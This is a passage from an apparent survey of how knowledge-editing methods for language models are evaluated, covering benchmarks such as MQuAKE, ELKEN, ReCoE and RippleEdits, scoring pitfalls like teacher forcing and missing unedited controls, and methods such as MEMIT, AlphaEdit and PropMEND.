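A model may also overapply an edit within a single sentence. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) started from a CounterFact edit that changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. An edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but if the sentence ends in "is not", it should complete it with anything else. Strictly speaking, the negated sentence is in scope, since the edit changes which completions are true. But like an out-of-scope question, it detects a model that gives the new answer whenever the subject's name appears.

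Liu and colleagues tested nine weight-editing methods on two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. They also negated the edits, for example by teaching a model that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English and then asking what it is. The table shows how often Llama gave the edit's target word, such as "English", after editing with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once. High percentages are good in the two columns where the edit and the question match, and bad in the other two.

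| Dataset | Edit "is", question "is" | Edit "is", question "is not" | Edit "is not", question "is not" | Edit "is not", question "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The most striking result is for reversed edits, which state that the target is wrong. After these edits, the model still gave the target as its answer 81.5% of the time on CounterFact, so the edits taught it roughly the opposite of what they stated.

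Liu and colleagues argue that the methods create a shortcut from the subject's name to the target word. This is plausible because the methods change how the model processes the last part of the name, here "Darrieux". These models process text from left to right, so their processing of "Darrieux" cannot depend on whether "is" or "is not" follows. Later parts of the network can still use the "not", but the edit does little to make them do so.

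The paper describes all nine methods as collapsing entirely on all four datasets, but its own results don't support this. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama completed the negated sentence with the target word at most 8.2% of the time after an ordinary edit with any of the methods. Ordinary edits also succeeded less often there, so the low figures may partly reflect weaker edits. But MEMIT still got 77.5% of those edits right, and a pure shortcut from name to target would probably produce the target after "is not" much more often.

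Some of the errors might have nothing to do with editing. In ordinary text, "is not" often introduces the answer a reader might expect, as in "The capital of Australia is not Sydney". A good control would have an unedited model complete negated sentences about facts it learned in its original training. If it often completed "Darrieux's mother tongue is not" with "French", the errors would be partly due to how the model handles negation.

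Liu and colleagues also turned each edit into a statement and asked the model to judge it true or false. After the Darrieux edit, for example, the model should accept that her mother tongue is English. With MEMIT on Qwen, 93.4% of the CounterFact edits succeeded when the model had to produce the target word, but the model accepted only 37.3% of the statements. On MQuAKE, the figures were 69.9% and 14.9%. The model usually rejected the statement, as a model that still held the old belief would. If the new format had simply confused it into guessing at random, it would have accepted about 50%.

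However, the correct answer was "true" every time. A model that called everything true would score 100%, and one with a habit of answering "false" would do badly however well it had learned the edits. This may explain an odd result for EMMET, another of the nine methods. On MQuAKE, only 38.2% of its edits to Qwen succeeded, but the model called 74.1% of the statements true. It's more likely that editing had made the model readier to say "true" than that it believed so many edits it couldn't produce when asked.

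The remedy is to pair each new statement with the old one. An edited model should accept that Darrieux's mother tongue is English and reject that it is French, and get credit only if it does both. The same would work for events. After the transfer, a model should accept that Messi plays in Serie A and reject that he plays in Major League Soccer. Adding a true statement about his birthplace would also detect a model that had started to reject everything it used to accept about him.

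## Telling propagation from answers the model already had

A right answer about a consequence is evidence of propagation only if the model would have answered differently without the edit. We can safely assume this for a question about Messi's new league but not for one about Inter Milan's ticket revenue, so a tester has to check how the model answers without the edit.

### Guessing, memory and newer training data

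A model can give the required answer without propagating the edit if the answer is easy to guess, if the model already remembers it, or if the model is newer than the benchmark and its training data covers the event the edit describes.

Guessing matters most for tendency questions. The ticket revenue question has only three options, and growth is a sensible bet for any famous club.

When an edit states a real fact, the model may answer correctly afterward because it already knew the fact. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, tested Llama2-7B on questions from three widely used editing datasets before editing it. The model correctly answered 37.5% of the questions from zsRE, 47.4% of those from a set of recent Wikidata facts, and 61.4% of those from a set of biographies. One form of finetuning then raised all three scores to 100% or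 just below, but more than a third of each final score came from questions the model could already answer.

Newer training data is a problem for benchmarks that use dated events. Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE-T, the part of MQuAKE with real changes, by comparing Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. Most differences were bookkeeping, such as reclassifying the *Encyclopédie* from an encyclopedia to a written work, so they kept only six relations in which a change usually reflects a real event. All the resulting edits replace one office-holder with another, as when Rishi Sunak became British prime minister.

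Zhong and colleagues left Vicuna-7B out of their main test on MQuAKE-T because it was recent enough that it had probably seen the new facts. But they still reported that it scored 84.4% on MQuAKE-T with their own retrieval method, MeLLo. The scores for unedited models in their tables don't show whether the models already knew the new answers, because they apparently count the old answers as correct.

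Li and colleagues tested unedited models on the new answers. These are their results, as percentages, on questions with two or three steps. AlphaEdit is another weight-editing method, and CODE is their own training method.

| Questions and method | Llama-3.1-8B, two steps | Llama-3.1-8B, three steps | Qwen-2.5-7B, two steps | Qwen-2.5-7B, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, unedited | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
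| MQuAKE-T, unedited | 52.3 | 59.5 | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| MQuAKE-T, MEMIT | 53.3 | 57.0 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| MQuAKE-T, AlphaEdit | 54.8 | 60.0 | 44.3 | 54.5 |
| MQuAKE-T, CODE | 85.3 | 70.5 | 79.3 | 76.0 |

The unedited models already gave the answers the edits required on more than half of the MQuAKE-T questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to training data that already included the changes. Lenient scoring can't be the main reason, because the same models scored almost zero on counterfactual questions under the same rule. With Llama, MEMIT scored 53.3%, only one point above the unedited model. Qwen scored lower after editing with AlphaEdit than before.

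The control also shows that CODE, with Llama, did about equally well on two-step questions about real and counterfactual changes. It scored 85.3% on the real changes and 67.0% on the counterfactual ones, but its gains over the unedited model were 33.0 and 65.5 points. Those gains understate how well it did on the real changes, because the unedited model already scored 52.3% on them and had less room to improve. CODE made up 69% of the available room on the real changes and 66% on the counterfactual ones.

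Zheng and colleagues consider MQuAKE-T useful from 2021 to 2023. Testers could keep refreshing the benchmark, but that takes a lot of resources and makes it harder to compare models whose training data ends at different times. Zheng and colleagues propose using invented future events instead.

### What counterfactual edits rule out

Peng and colleagues use counterfactual events to rule out prior knowledge. The unedited models' very low scores on counterfactual questions suggest that this works well for most facts. Messi might play in any of dozens of football leagues, so a lucky guess is unlikely. The edit also has to overcome the model's old answer.

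Neither point applies to ticket revenue, because there are few possible answers and the model has no old answer that conflicts with the required one. Using a counterfactual event guarantees that the model wasn't trained on text about it, but the model might still predict the expected trend without the edit.

ELKEN's factual questions with the answer "unknown" have a similar weakness. A model that never learned a player's jersey number would correctly answer "unknown" even without the edit about his transfer.

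Counterfactual edits can also conflict with other things the model has learned. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, which makes it unclear how to answer a question about who will win the 2028 European football championship. In 38% of MQuAKE's counterfactual edits, the subject and its original object appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles. After training on edits to such well-established facts, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts. So a low score on counterfactual edits may partly reflect the strength of this conflict.

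### A high score from a model that had barely learned the events

ELKEN's finetuning results show why tendency questions need a control. Peng and colleagues trained three open models on descriptions of the test events for three epochs. The table compares this finetuning with giving the same models the event in the prompt. All figures are percentages, and "correctness" is the share of open-ended answers that received full marks for predicting the right tendency.

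| Model | Facts, finetuned | Multiple choice, finetuned | Multiple choice, event in prompt | Correctness, finetuned | Correctness, event in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2.3 | 41.3 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 41.5 |
| TULU 2 | 4.7 | 53.9 | 75.9 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 65.4 | 88.0 | 60.1 | 62.3 |

The finetuned Mistral 7B had hardly learned the events, yet it chose the expected tendency 65.4% of the time. Its locality on multiple-choice tendency questions was 100.0%, which means that training did not change its answers to out-of-scope questions. If training also left its in-scope answers unchanged, the unedited model would have scored about 65% too. The event in the prompt would then account for only about 23 of the 88 points that Mistral scored with in-context editing.

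Random guessing is unlikely to explain Mistral's 65.4%. Even a model that always ruled out "no significant change" and guessed between the other two options would get only about half the questions right. That might explain TULU 2's 53.9%, but Mistral was probably picking the more plausible option.

In the open-ended results, having the event in the prompt raised correctness by only about two points for GPT-J and Mistral, and TULU 2 did slightly better without it. A model could get full marks for correctness by predicting the right direction for reasons unrelated to the event.

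All this suggests, but doesn't prove, that an unedited model could score well. The in-scope questions are mostly about the events' own subjects, so training may have affected answers to them more than answers to the out-of-scope questions. For instance, a model might come to associate Inter Milan with good news without being able to name Messi's new club. The factual score could also be too low, since ELKEN requires an exact match. But Mistral gave exactly the same answer as before to two-thirds of the out-of-scope factual questions, so finetuning probably hadn't ruined its ability to answer in the required format.

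An unedited control would distinguish propagation from answers the model already had, but none of the paper's tables includes one for in-scope questions. The guide to the code that Peng and colleagues released lists scripts for in-context editing, finetuning, SERAC and retrieval, but doesn't mention an unedited run. The researchers must have run the unedited models on the out-of-scope questions, because they needed those answers to measure locality. Adding the in-scope control would have taken one more pass through 3,968 questions per model, which would have been cheap, since all the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cost about $600 in total.

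### Comparing each answer with the earlier one

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 in-scope tendency questions. The model gives the answer the edit requires to 60 of them before the edit and to 80 afterward. The before-and-after results might look like this:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

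Raw reliability is 80%, the figure ELKEN would report. The net gain is 20 points, since 25 answers became right and 5 became wrong. The flip rate is the share of initially wrong answers that became right:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{25}{25 + 15} = 62.5\%$$

The tester needs to record the answer to every question before and after the edit, because the totals alone don't determine the flip rate, which is the share of initially wrong answers that became right. If the model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly before the edit and 80 after, and no right answers changed, then 20 of the 40 wrong answers became right and the flip rate is 50%. The totals would be the same if all 40 wrong answers became right and 20 right answers became wrong, but the flip rate would be 100%.

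An edit can also change answers by disturbing the model. Suppose it changes 10% of the answers to out-of-scope questions, which it should have left alone. Subtracting this from the 62.5% flip rate leaves 52.5 points that the disturbance doesn't explain. Of the 60 answers that were right before the edit, 5 (8.3%) became wrong, which is no more than the disturbance would be expected to cause.

The subtraction is only a rough correction. With three options, a model that randomly changes a wrong answer will land on the right one about half the time, so subtracting 5 points might be fairer. On a factual question such as which league Messi plays in, a random change would hardly ever produce the right answer. But ELKEN's out-of-scope questions may have unusually stable answers, because a model is less likely to change its answer about how many official languages Canada will have than about a club's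 revenue.

Mistral's results with the event in the prompt show how much this can matter. The event changed 64.4% of its answers to out-of-scope multiple-choice questions. If the unedited model would have scored 65.4% on the in-scope questions, the rise to 88.0% implies a flip rate between 65% and 100%. Subtracting 64.4 leaves between 1 and 36 points. This probably overcorrects, because many of the out-of-scope changes may have been to "no significant change", which is rarely the right answer to an in-scope question. A better control would be to ask the same in-scope questions with an unrelated event in the prompt.

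Paired scoring can also miss real propagation. Of the 55 answers that were right both before and after the edit, some may have started as guesses and become inferences from the edit. For example, if a model predicts higher revenue by default before the edit, then predicts it afterward because Messi is coming, paired scoring doesn't count this as propagation. Comparing the probability the model assigns to a rise before and after the edit could reveal the difference.

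### Pairing each event with its opposite

Another way to rule out habitual answers is to test each event alongside its opposite. In one run, the edit is that Inter Milan has signed Messi. In the other, Messi already plays for Inter Milan, and the edit is that the club has sold him. The question about ticket revenue stays the same, but the right answer changes from a rise to a fall. The model gets credit only if it answers correctly both times.

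A model that always predicts growth gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs. A model that guesses at random between a rise and a fall gets a quarter of the pairs right. The method doesn't need an unedited run and, unlike paired scoring, gives credit when the edit supports an answer the model would have given anyway.

For events and tendencies, this control is only a proposal. In the closest published test, Liu and colleagues edited models with a statement or its negation and found that the models often gave the same answer after either edit. Their test covers single facts, but a model that responds to Inter Milan's name instead of to what happened there would also give the same answer after either edit.

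ELKEN already includes several kinds of events that could form pairs of opposites, such as marriages and divorces, election wins and losses, and the founding and closing of organizations. But its questions aren't written so that opposite events have opposite answers. Some events also lack a clear opposite. If a peace deal collapses, for example, the war may continue as before, so the answer could be "no change" rather than "less stable". Even when two events are opposites, the questions must be about whether each event makes an outcome more or less likely, not which outcome is more likely overall.

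To pass the test, a model would have to respond to the event, which ELKEN's tendency score doesn't require. Passing would not prove that the model had reasoned carefully, though, because it could simply predict a rise after good news and a fall after bad news.

### Counting answers that flip

ReCoE, the benchmark in *Propagation and Pitfalls*, puts before-and-after comparison at the center of its scoring. It has 5,037 questions of six kinds:

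| Kind of reasoning | Example | Original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative | What is the largest city in British Columbia? | Vancouver |
| Comparative | Which distilled spirit has an alcohol content of 35% or less? | Mekhong |
| Sorting | Order Nanaimo, Victoria and Seattle from smallest to largest | Victoria, Nanaimo, Seattle |
| Counting | How many symphonies did Beethoven compose? | 9 |
| Aggregation | How many states and provinces do the US, Canada and Mexico have in total? | 92 |
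| Subtraction | How many more provinces does Mexico have than Canada? | 22 |

Some questions come from existing datasets or were written by hand, and Anthropic's model Claude generated the rest. Claude also proposed a false answer to each question and facts that would support it. For example, the Chicago Blackhawks have won the Stanley Cup six times and the Pittsburgh Penguins five times, so swapping the teams makes the Penguins the more successful team. For questions about quantities, the builders changed the numbers instead.

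The main measure, *correct_flip*, counts only changes from the true answer to the one the edited facts support, so a model that already favored the Penguins gets no credit. The published percentages mostly fit a calculation based only on questions the model answered correctly before the edit, which makes some samples small. For example, only 52 of the smallest model's direct answers to aggregation questions appear to have been correct initially, so its score of 7.69% would represent four flips.

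The experimenters tested three sizes of Tülu, an open instruction-following model. They put the false facts in the prompt, finetuned the model on them with a memory-saving method called QLoRA, or edited the weights with MEMIT. The table gives the average *correct_flip* across the six kinds of question, as a percentage. Each cell lists the figure for direct answers first, then the figure for answers with written reasoning.

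| Model size | Facts in prompt | QLoRA | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 24.7 / 31.3 | 8.2 / 14.0 | 8.7 / 2.8 |
| 13 billion | 27.8 / 44.7 | 8.6 / 11.5 | 9.8 / 5.5 |
| 33 billion | 39.1 / 54.8 | 6.7 / 12.5 | Not tested |

Larger models made much better use of facts in the prompt, but finetuning didn't improve with size. To find out why, *Propagation and Pitfalls* splits the task into two steps. Let $Q$ be the question, $CF$ the false facts, $CA$ the answer they support, and $P'$ the edited model's probabilities:

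$$P'(CA \mid Q) = P'(CF \mid Q)\, P'(CA \mid Q, CF)$$

To answer the question, the model has to recall the new facts and then reason from them. Before testing either step, the experimenters checked whether the edits had made the false facts more probable than the true ones. If a false fact was already more probable before the edit, the edit had to widen the gap to pass, so the check controls for what the model already believed.

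QLoRA usually passed the check. After the edit, 81% of the 7-billion-parameter model's written reasoning still supported its final answer, down from 87%. The main problem was recall, because the model often failed to use the new facts in its reasoning. MEMIT did much more damage, leaving only 15% of the model's reasoning coherent.

This damage exposes a weakness in *correct_flip*. When answering directly, the 13-billion-parameter model edited with MEMIT flipped 41.5% of its comparative answers but only 0.4% of its superlative ones. If a question offers two teams, a damaged model that switches to the other one gets the same credit as a model that reasoned from the new facts. Some of the comparative flips may therefore be accidental. Measuring how often the model also switched on similar questions whose correct answers the edit didn't change would help identify them.

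### Keeping only questions the model gets wrong

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark, HalluEditBench, from real facts that a model gets wrong before editing. They collected 143,557 triples from Wikidata, discarded those with more than one possible answer, and turned the rest into questions. For each of three models, they found more than 12,000 questions that it answered incorrectly and sampled about 2,000 for the benchmark. Each model therefore starts at 0% on its questions, so any correct answer after editing counts as an improvement.

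Under this stricter test, the finetuning method that scored about 100% on the older datasets scored only around 60% with two of the three models. The earlier results had made it look better at correcting errors than it was.

A model that scores 0% on the original questions before an edit may still answer questions about their consequences correctly. In one example, an edit changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, so the chief scientist's country of birth should change from Russia to Poland. The unedited models answered some questions of this kind correctly despite getting the underlying fact wrong. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the answers directly. After editing, most methods scored below the unedited model on these questions, and only in-context editing brought a slight improvement. If the unedited models hadn't been tested on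 the same questions, the remaining correct answers could have been mistaken for propagation.

Filtering can also select questions that the model got wrong because of bad luck or awkward wording, not missing knowledge. In Huang and colleagues' test, the unedited models got every original question wrong but got some right when the questions were rephrased. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right on each attempt. About 50 will be wrong on the first attempt and pass the filter, and about 25 of those will be right on the second, without any edit. To account for this, a tester could use one set of attempts to choose the questions and a fresh set to measure the starting score.

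The filter also hides cases where the edit made a right answer wrong. In the earlier example with 100 questions, it would keep only the 40 that the model first got wrong, 25 of which became right, and leave out the five that went from right to wrong. Because each model gets its own set of questions, differences between models may also partly reflect the questions.

For tendency questions, filtering could make errors in the answer key more common. About 15% of the generated answers in ELKEN's initial sample were wrong. Suppose an unedited model agrees with 60 of 85 correct answers but only 3 of 15 incorrect ones. Keeping only the questions where the model disagrees with the key would leave 25 with correct answers and 12 with incorrect ones, so the key would be wrong for nearly a third of the new test. A model could then lose points for sensibly predicting that Messi's arrival will help ticket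 sales.

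## How different editing methods score

A model may answer even a well-written question wrongly because of how the tester installed the edit. If the news of Messi's transfer is in the prompt, the model can refer to it while working out his new league, but if the news is only in the weights, the model has to recall it first, often when the question doesn't mention it. In most comparisons since 2024, models have inferred the consequences of an event much more often when it was in the prompt than when it was edited into the weights.

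### ELKEN's comparison in 2024

Peng and colleagues got their best results with in-context editing. The table shows six models' scores as percentages. A free-form answer about a tendency counts as right only if it gets full marks overall.

| Model | Factual questions right | Edits with all facts right | Edits with all free-form tendencies right | Edits with everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
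| GPT-J | 49.9 | 17.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| TULU 2 | 63.8 | 30.5 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 | 26.6 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.1 | 20.0 | 33.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 40.3 | 29.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 65.6 | 24.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

GPT-4 answered 73.5% of the factual questions correctly but got every fact right for only 39.0% of the edits. Much of that drop is arithmetic. With independent errors, GPT-4's chances of getting two, three or four questions all right would be

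$$0.735^2 \approx 0.54, \qquad 0.735^3 \approx 0.40, \qquad 0.735^4 \approx 0.29$$

ELKEN's factual events have about 3.7 in-scope questions on average, so GPT-4 would be expected to score roughly 32%. It scored somewhat higher, perhaps because its errors cluster in particular events.

The edit-level score can also separate models with similar accuracy on individual questions. TULU 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro all answered between 63% and 66% of the factual questions correctly, but their edit-level scores ranged from 20.0% to 30.5%. GPT-3.5 scored lowest, probably because it failed most of the questions that need background knowledge, and one wrong answer to such a question fails the whole event.

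The last column is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 got everything right for 27.1% of the edits but got the facts right for only 20.0%. This is possible because the events that Peng and colleagues added for the tendency half have no factual questions, so GPT-3.5 can get everything right on those events by getting the tendencies right.

Finetuned Mistral 7B got all the facts right for just 0.2% of the edits, yet its combined score was 10.5%, slightly above the model's 9.9% with dense retrieval. Nearly all of the finetuned model's successes must have been on events with no factual questions, where the test didn't check whether the model had learned what happened.

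In-context editing requires the right event to be found first. When it had to be retrieved, GPT-4's score on factual questions fell by about 5 points with dense retrieval and 9 with sparse retrieval, which matches words instead of meaning. On multiple-choice questions about tendencies, the score fell by about 9 and 17 points respectively, probably because those questions often share few words with the event.

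### How testers gave away part of the answer

Peng and colleagues left out weight editing, which had a reputation for near-perfect results on single facts. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does as well in ordinary question answering. They took questions that Llama-2-7B had got wrong, edited the right answers into the model and asked again. Six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

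One reason is a practice called teacher forcing. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Under teacher forcing, the tester feeds in the correct earlier tokens, even if the model predicted different ones, and checks only its prediction of the next one.

Suppose the right answer is "Serie A", with each word a single token, and the model first predicts "Major". The tester marks that wrong but then supplies "Serie", which makes "A" easy to predict. The model gets half credit, although without that help it would have written "Major League Soccer".

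The usual tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so they miss cases where a model gives the new answer and then retracts it.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each practice separately, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions. The scores are percentages averaged over five editing methods. Those in the first row are based on matching tokens, and those in the second come from an LLM judge.

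| Change to the test | Bare question | Question with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop supplying the correct tokens | 97.1 → 93.1 | 80.5 → 61.3 |
| Let the model finish its answer | 90.6 → 29.8 | 54.5 → 34.4 |

When the prompt contained only the question, cutting off the output inflated scores far more than teacher forcing did. When the prompt also included instructions, each of the two practices inflated scores by about 20 points.

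The stricter test may be too harsh as a measure of belief. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated his name over and over. The repetition is a defect in its writing, but it doesn't suggest that the model rejected the edit. Another answer, "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", is more worrying because the continuation makes the edited fact nonsensical.

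Yang and colleagues left out questions about consequences, which they regard as a matter of reasoning. But the Serie A example suggests that the same practices would inflate scores on those questions too.

### Weight editors on ELKEN's events

He et al. avoided both practices when they tested weight editors on ELKEN's factual half. The models generated free-form answers, and a separate language model compared them with the answer key.

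The tested weight editors differ mainly in how they limit the change to the model's weights. ROME changes one layer, and MEMIT spreads the change over several so that it can store many facts. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should leave a sample of existing knowledge intact. All of them alter what the model retrieves when it reads a name such as "Messi". If the model has stored his league separately from his club, editing the club may leave the old league in place.

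These methods need triples, so GPT-4o converted each event into a set of them. The context-based methods received the original news item. One of them, He and colleagues' own baseline SCR, searches a list of stored events and has the model choose the relevant one or none.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentages. "One event" means the tester restored the original model after each event, and "in sequence" means the edits accumulated.

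| Method | In-scope, one event | Out-of-scope, one event | In-scope, in sequence | Out-of-scope, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.1 | 56.7 | 7.1 | 56.7 |
| ROME | 17.4 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.6 | 40.6 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| WISE | 4.7 | 33.5 | 6.0 | 47.9 |
| Event in prompt | 46.2 | 66.3 | 46.2 | 66.3 |
| SCR | 43.6 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 50.9 |

The unedited model scored 7.1% on the factual questions, a control that ELKEN's own results lacked. The questions are therefore hard to guess, so nearly all of the 39-point gain from putting the event in the prompt is due to the event. ROME gained about 10 points and AlphaEdit gained 7.5. On the older Llama-2-7B, MEMIT scored 3.0%, below the unedited model's 5.9%.

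He and colleagues label the out-of-scope scores "locality", but the scores measure how many of the answers are true. They can't be the share of unchanged answers, because an unedited model would then score 100%. Editing in a single event with ROME cut the score from 56.7% to 23.4%. This may be partly because one event becomes several triples, which ROME applies one after another. After many events in sequence, ROME's scores fell to zero.

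The comparison is somewhat unfair to the weight editors, because the triple (Messi, member of, Inter Milan) doesn't convey that Inter Miami has lost its captain, whereas a news item about the transfer implies it. This could matter a lot, since the answer to more than a third of ELKEN's factual test questions is "unknown".

The same gap appeared on zsRE, where every edit is already a single fact, so information lost in conversion can't explain it there. After all the edits, AlphaEdit's model recalled 69.5% of the new facts but correctly answered only 8.6% of the questions about their consequences. With the fact in the prompt, the figures were 74.8% and 53.8%.

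Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help a weight edit. He et al. edited a reasoning model to say that the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth, was Dagobert. The model began with "Dagobert? Wait, no" and eventually settled on Clovis I, which is neither the edited answer nor the true one. Writing out its reasoning gave the model more chances to drift from the edit.

### Separating propagation from damage

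Singh compared methods on RippleEdits, giving each one the same 100 edits. On Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval scored 0.438 overall, compared with 0.168 for AlphaEdit and 0.152 for the unedited model. The small difference between AlphaEdit and the unedited model doesn't necessarily mean that AlphaEdit did almost nothing.

The methods compare differently when the score is split into propagation and preservation. In this table, propagation is the percentage of correct answers about what the edit changes, and preservation is the percentage of correct answers about what it should not change.

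| Method | Qwen: propagation | Qwen: preservation | GPT-J: propagation | GPT-J: preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.3 | 37.2 | 2.6 | 17.0 |
| Retrieval | 45.3 | 40.8 | 45.7 | 27.6 |
| INLAY | 34.6 | 17.0 | 31.3 | 5.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 20.6 | 9.3 | 17.0 | 8.2 |
| ROME | 16.5 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 |
| WISE | 5.1 | 32.5 | 47.7 | 7.3 |

AlphaEdit raised propagation on Qwen from 4.3% to 20.6% but lowered preservation from 37.2% to 9.3%, and neither change was visible in the average. On GPT-J, WISE had slightly higher propagation than retrieval but ruined most of the model's other answers. WISE was also the only method tested with accumulating edits, so its results are less comparable with the rest.

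INLAY, Singh's editor, applies an edit by making the model recite a stored answer word for word, and it can't combine that answer with anything else. It could score 34.6% only if many of the "propagation" questions have the edited fact itself as their answer. For example, to answer the question about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, a model has to recognize that the edit about Prince applies, but it doesn't have to work out a new answer.

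*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) reports that the answer appeared word for word in the edit for 1,373 of the 2,959 propagation questions (46%) in its RippleEdits test set. It scores these questions separately from the rest, which would be good practice for anyone using RippleEdits.

### Why weight edits do damage

A possible explanation for the damage comes from Ren and colleagues. When a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers that represents it. These numbers vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ren and colleagues compare the change an edit causes along direction *k* with the normal variation in that direction:

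$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is the change along the direction, $n$ is the number of sample inputs, and $\sigma_k$ measures how strongly those inputs vary along it. In one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $\sigma_k$ ranged from about 505 down to 0.00012. A change of a given size is therefore about four million times larger, relative to normal variation, in the weakest direction than in the strongest.

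The mathematics is sound, but it does not show whether the weakest directions matter. If a direction has little effect on later layers, even a huge relative change along it could be harmless.

Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that the distortion is connected to performance. For ROME and MEMIT, more distortion across a sequence of edits was associated with worse answers about consequences (correlations of −0.86 and −0.81). For AlphaEdit, the correlation was 0.35, too weak to distinguish from chance. Distortion and errors may both grow simply because edits accumulate, so the correlations don't establish that one causes the other. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a hypothesis that further tests could refute, and they allow that better-constrained weight editing might still work.

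In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the damage by planning several changes together. For each edit, their system lists related facts that should change and others that should not. It then searches for internal representations that produce all the new answers, penalizing large changes to facts close to the protected ones. If the plan still looks unlikely to produce the right answers, the system skips the edit, which counts as a failure in the results.

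On RippleEdits with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, this raised accuracy on logical generalization from AlphaEdit's 60.5% to 72.1%. Accuracy on other facts about the same subject rose from 55.7% to 72.4%. Recall of the edits themselves fell slightly, from 99.2% to 96.2%.

But the model didn't have to infer these consequences unaided, because the editor supplied related facts along with their new values. If an editor installs both Messi's club and his league, the model can simply recall the league. Huang and colleagues gave the competing methods the same related facts, so the comparison between editors is fair, but it measures how well each one installs a group of facts, not how well the model infers the consequences of a single edited fact.

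### Training for consequences

Plain finetuning trains a model to predict the words of a news item, but doesn't reward it for using the news to answer a different question. One remedy is to add the consequences to the training data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models generalized better from facts in a prompt than from finetuning on the same facts. The gap narrowed when the finetuning data also included inferences that a language model had written after reading the facts.

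Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, compared several kinds of extra training data and got the best results from questions and answers. Much as in *EVEDIT*'s Self-Edit, the model writes the questions itself, answers them with the news item in its prompt, and then trains on these questions and answers without the news item. On mathematics and coding, larger models trained this way did nearly as well as models given the news in the prompt. The benefit almost disappeared when Park and colleagues kept the news item in front of each training question. The model could take the answer from the prompt, so training did little to store the news in its weights.

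PropMEND builds the lesson into the update itself. It adds a second network that learns how to adjust the first one. Given a new fact *f*, ordinary finetuning computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights *W* so that the text of *f* becomes more probable. PropMEND's second network, $g_\phi$, transforms that gradient before applying it, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\, g_\phi\big(\nabla_W[-\log p_W(f)]\big)$$

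The second network then trains on how well the updated model answers *P* questions about the fact's consequences:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{c}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde{W}}(a_i \mid q_i) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\tilde{W}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term falls as the correct answers $a_i$ to the questions $q_i$ become more probable. The second term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on an unrelated input *x*, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. After this training, the second network can process a new fact without any questions about its consequences.

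These are the results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on RippleEdits, as percentages of the propagation questions.

| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Edit in prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |
| Plain finetuning | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| MEMIT (better of two versions) | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |

Plain finetuning scores very well on the first kind of question but worse than the unedited model on the second. PropMEND does as well as finetuning on the first kind and as well as prompting on the second.

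Some of PropMEND's gain may not come from the edited facts. Its accuracy also rose on questions that the edits should not affect, from 27.7% to 35.4% where the answer wasn't in the edit. The second network had trained on thousands of other RippleEdits examples, so it may have learned to make the model better at that style of question. Applying an update from an unrelated fact and then asking the same propagation questions would show how much of the gain comes from this general improvement.

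Liu and colleagues also built a cleaner test with invented people. In one example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model has to name the currency of the country where he was born. PropMEND scored 64.0% when the kinds of questions and the real entities, such as countries, had appeared in its training, about the same as prompting (63.1%). When both were new, PropMEND scored 17.7%, compared with 51.9% for prompting and 9.1% for the unedited model.

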